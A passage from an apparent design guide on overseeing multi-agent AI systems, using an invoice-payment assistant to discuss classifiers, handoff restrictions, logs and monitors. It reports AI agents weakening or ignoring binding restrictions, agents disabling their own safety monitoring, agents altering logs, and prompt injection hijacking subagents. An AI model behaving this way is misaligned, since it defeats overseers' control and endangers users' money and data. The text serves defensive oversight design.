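An undivided agent is also hard to oversee. If it can run code and read the bank credential, any command might make a payment, so the overseer has to understand every command. In the divided assistant, money can leave only through the payment tool, so the overseer can watch that tool for payments. Chrome's critic relies on a similar checkpoint, reviewing each proposed action before the action takes effect.

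Handoffs can also be checkpoints. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that decides whether to approve risky actions in the user's place. When a parent agent delegates a task to a subagent, the classifier first checks the task against what the user wrote, because the parent's instructions can pass for the user's once they reach the subagent. When the task is finished, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because a web page or file may have hijacked it even if the task was harmless. If the classifier finds a problem in this review, it adds a warning to the results before the parent reads them.

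Designs that fix the plan in advance also let the overseer read it before the agent acts. The program for paying Hartley Print is a dozen lines long and contains one payment. There is some evidence that people take plans more seriously than individual requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The comparison is rough, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single requests are probably harmless.

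A controlled test suggests that the low figure partly reflects inattention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, a few checkpoints where a person makes a substantial decision are probably more useful than hundreds of small ones.

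Few users would read through a long plan, such as one of CaMeL's programs for operating a computer, before every task. Software such as CaMeLoT's model checker has to do most of the checking for these plans.

The third benefit is a record that the agent can't rewrite. An agent with full access to the machine it runs on may be able to delete or change its own logs. When the harness and the tools run separately, they can write the log somewhere the model can't reach, as with the session log in Anthropic's Managed Agents.

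### Record each call and its author

Division provides these benefits only if the developer builds for them, starting with the log. Li and Wang's benchmark is a good example, despite the limits of its results. For every tool call, the environment records the arguments, a digest of the result and the component that made the call. The code that runs the architecture fills in the component's name, so a model can't misattribute a call.

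A name such as "email reader" isn't enough if several copies run at once. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for each running instance, so that a reviewer can tell which one took an action. For the invoice assistant, each entry should also identify the module that delegated the work and the authenticated user message that started the task. It should include each argument's label, so that the reviewer can see whether an account number came from the saved list or from a PDF.

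Li and Wang check the rules by replaying the recorded calls against a fresh copy of the environment. Whether a call was allowed depends on how things stood when the agent made it. If the user deletes Hartley Print from the saved suppliers on Friday, a check against Friday's list would wrongly flag Tuesday's payment. A replay uses Tuesday's list, and would also catch a payment the agent made to an unlisted account that someone later added to the list.

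When an agent runs its own code, the log may show only that a script ran, so the developer should also have the sandbox's network gateway record each outside connection.

### Specify what a handoff must contain

A handoff can mention a restriction without conveying that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing model finds that a document can't leave the company because security approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that someone will complete later and that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The next model acknowledges that approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

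Sun and colleagues represent such a restriction with four fields: a stop label, the condition that has to be met, the person who can resolve it, and a safe alternative in the meantime. For the invoice, the fields might be "do not pay", "the account on the invoice differs from the saved one", "the user", and "ask the user to phone the supplier".

To test whether the fields matter, they took 64 handoffs, nearly all of which had weakened a restriction, and gave each to a model that had to choose the next action. They did this twice for each handoff, through two different model routes:

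| Change | Model recognized the restriction | Model chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Restore everything except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Leave the handoff as it is, but tell the model to check authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The 85.2% doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because Sun and colleagues put the handoff writers under pressures such as a deadline and told the acting model to treat the handoff as authoritative. The comparison between rows is more useful. In the last row, the outcome is almost always safe, but the handoff is as misleading as before, and the next module to read it may not check it. An overseer who looks only at outcomes would miss the problem.

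Liu's orderly lists and Stojanovska and colleagues' requests to report failures suggest that prompts alone are a weak way to get complete handoffs. Ordinary code can help. The harness records which tool calls failed, so it can attach that list to a subagent's report without relying on the subagent to mention it. Code can also reject a handoff that leaves a required field empty. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent asks another to book a flight to Sydney. The booking agent guesses the departure airport and cabin class wrong when the request is free text, but stops and asks when the request is a form with those fields left empty.

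Code can check that a field is filled in, but usually not that its contents are right. For a long task, the developer should therefore follow Liu's results and have the model write each summary from the stored record instead of the previous summary. The record includes any text that strangers wrote, so the summary needs the same labels as its sources, and the authorizer should still read only the user's own messages.

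Making handoffs complete conflicts with keeping them narrow enough to protect the planner. A free-text field would let the email reader warn that the bill is already paid, but it would also let a thief's text reach the planner. One compromise is to let the email reader choose from a short list of warnings: "already paid", "cancelled", "new bank details" and "something else". Any of these warnings pauses the payment and shows the PDF to the user. A hostile PDF could still cause a needless pause or suppress a warning, but it couldn't give the planner instructions.

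The developer can also avoid some handoffs. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with four ways of dividing work among several. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the single agent completed 77% of command-line tasks, in which each step tends to depend on many earlier ones, while the divided systems completed 69% to 75%. On everyday tasks that separate more easily, the single agent scored 62 and the divided systems 63 to 74. These scores measure performance, not oversight, but dividing closely linked steps also creates more places to lose a fact. A security boundary has to go where the untrusted content or the credential is. Where security doesn't require a boundary, it makes sense to keep closely linked steps in one module.

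### Join the records

A monitor that watches each subagent alone can miss harm that is spread across several of them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with an invented support desk of 45 agents and no attacker. The general support agents pass 13% of cases to technical specialists, where 12% is normal, so their own monitor reports nothing unusual. The combined records show that 18% of all cases are going in circles among several agents, and that only 67% of cases are resolved by a single agent, instead of the expected 85%.

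Every log entry needs a task identifier that stays the same across handoffs, the parent module's identifier, and a position in a common order of events. A reviewer can then trace a payment back through the payee check, the reader and the PDF to the user's request. Reid and colleagues also suggest drawing the flow of information between agents as a graph and giving reviewers tools to search and group the logs, because few people can keep track of a long chain of handoffs unaided.

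### A wide view and little power

The overseer needs to see what all the modules are doing, but it doesn't need their powers. An overseer that reads emails and private files already has two of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If it could also make payments or send messages, a planted email that deceived it could do as much damage as it could in an undivided agent.

Reid and colleagues say reviewers need to be able to stop an agent, pause its work, revoke its access to a tool, and undo actions that haven't yet taken final effect. Without these powers, a reviewer may see a problem but be unable to act on it. A stop also has to reach every subagent, since one that keeps running after its parent stops can continue working with nobody in charge of it.

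It is safest if the overseer can only take authority away. It can block a payment that the other checks would allow, but its approval can't override the payee check. A thief who deceives the overseer then gains nothing unless the other checks fail too. The thief could still use a planted message to make the overseer halt every payment, so a person should be able to review its decisions and restart the agent. Undoing an action, such as by reversing a payment or restoring a file, can itself do harm, so it is better to limit the overseer to canceling actions that are still waiting.

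The agent must also be unable to change how the overseer works. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Claude Code's classifier has rules against disabling logs and changing the agent's own permission settings, but a classifier sometimes misses violations. The developer should therefore keep the log and the monitor's settings and instructions under an account that no module of the agent can use.

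### What the overseer should read

Showing the overseer the full record can mislead it, because the record contains planted text and the agent's own explanations, which may be persuasive and wrong. Anthropic therefore lets Claude Code's classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that it can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, putting both back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

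The restricted view hides where the agent got the values it uses. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. In the invoice example, it would see a payment to account 41872093 but not the source of the number. Labels could restore much of the missing information, since the harness can mark a number as coming from an outside email without showing the classifier the email.

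The classifier isn't reliable enough to be the only check. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

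Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, provide further evidence for judging an agent by its actions. They measured how well monitors distinguish runs in which an agent obeys a planted instruction from runs in which it refuses. The score is the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, and monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52. Part of this gap arose because the harmless runs contained the same planted text as the harmful ones, so a monitor that judged the text alone had little to distinguish them by. But an overseer faces the same problem in practice, because an agent that reads strangers' mail will often meet planted instructions and should mostly ignore them.

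In the same benchmark's injection attacks, the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completed action was typically only two messages long. An overseer who reads the log later can learn what happened, but preventing the harm requires a check that holds the action until the review is finished.

The joined record also creates a privacy problem. Division kept the payslips away from the email reader and the bank details away from the mail tool, but a log that stores everything brings them together again, and anyone who breaks into it can read it all. A developer can reduce the risk by storing the contents of emails and files separately, encrypted, and putting only a reference and a label in the log. The automatic reviewer works from the references. A person investigating a particular payment can open the contents for that task alone, and the system records that they did. Bank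 credentials should never enter the log.

This leaves an automatic overseer that checks every consequential action but sees little of what strangers wrote, and a human overseer who can see everything about a task but looks at few tasks. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks the human looks at. Reid and colleagues recommend sending people the actions that are irreversible, unusual or high in impact, and capping the number of reviews per person. When the queue exceeds that cap, the system should slow down or pause less important agents.

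They also recommend testing the reviewers. One method is to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Another is to pick a completed task and ask a reviewer to reconstruct from the records what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. For the invoice assistant, the developer could pick a payment that the payee check refused and ask the reviewer which module supplied the wrong value. If the reviewer can find out only by asking the agent, the log is incomplete.
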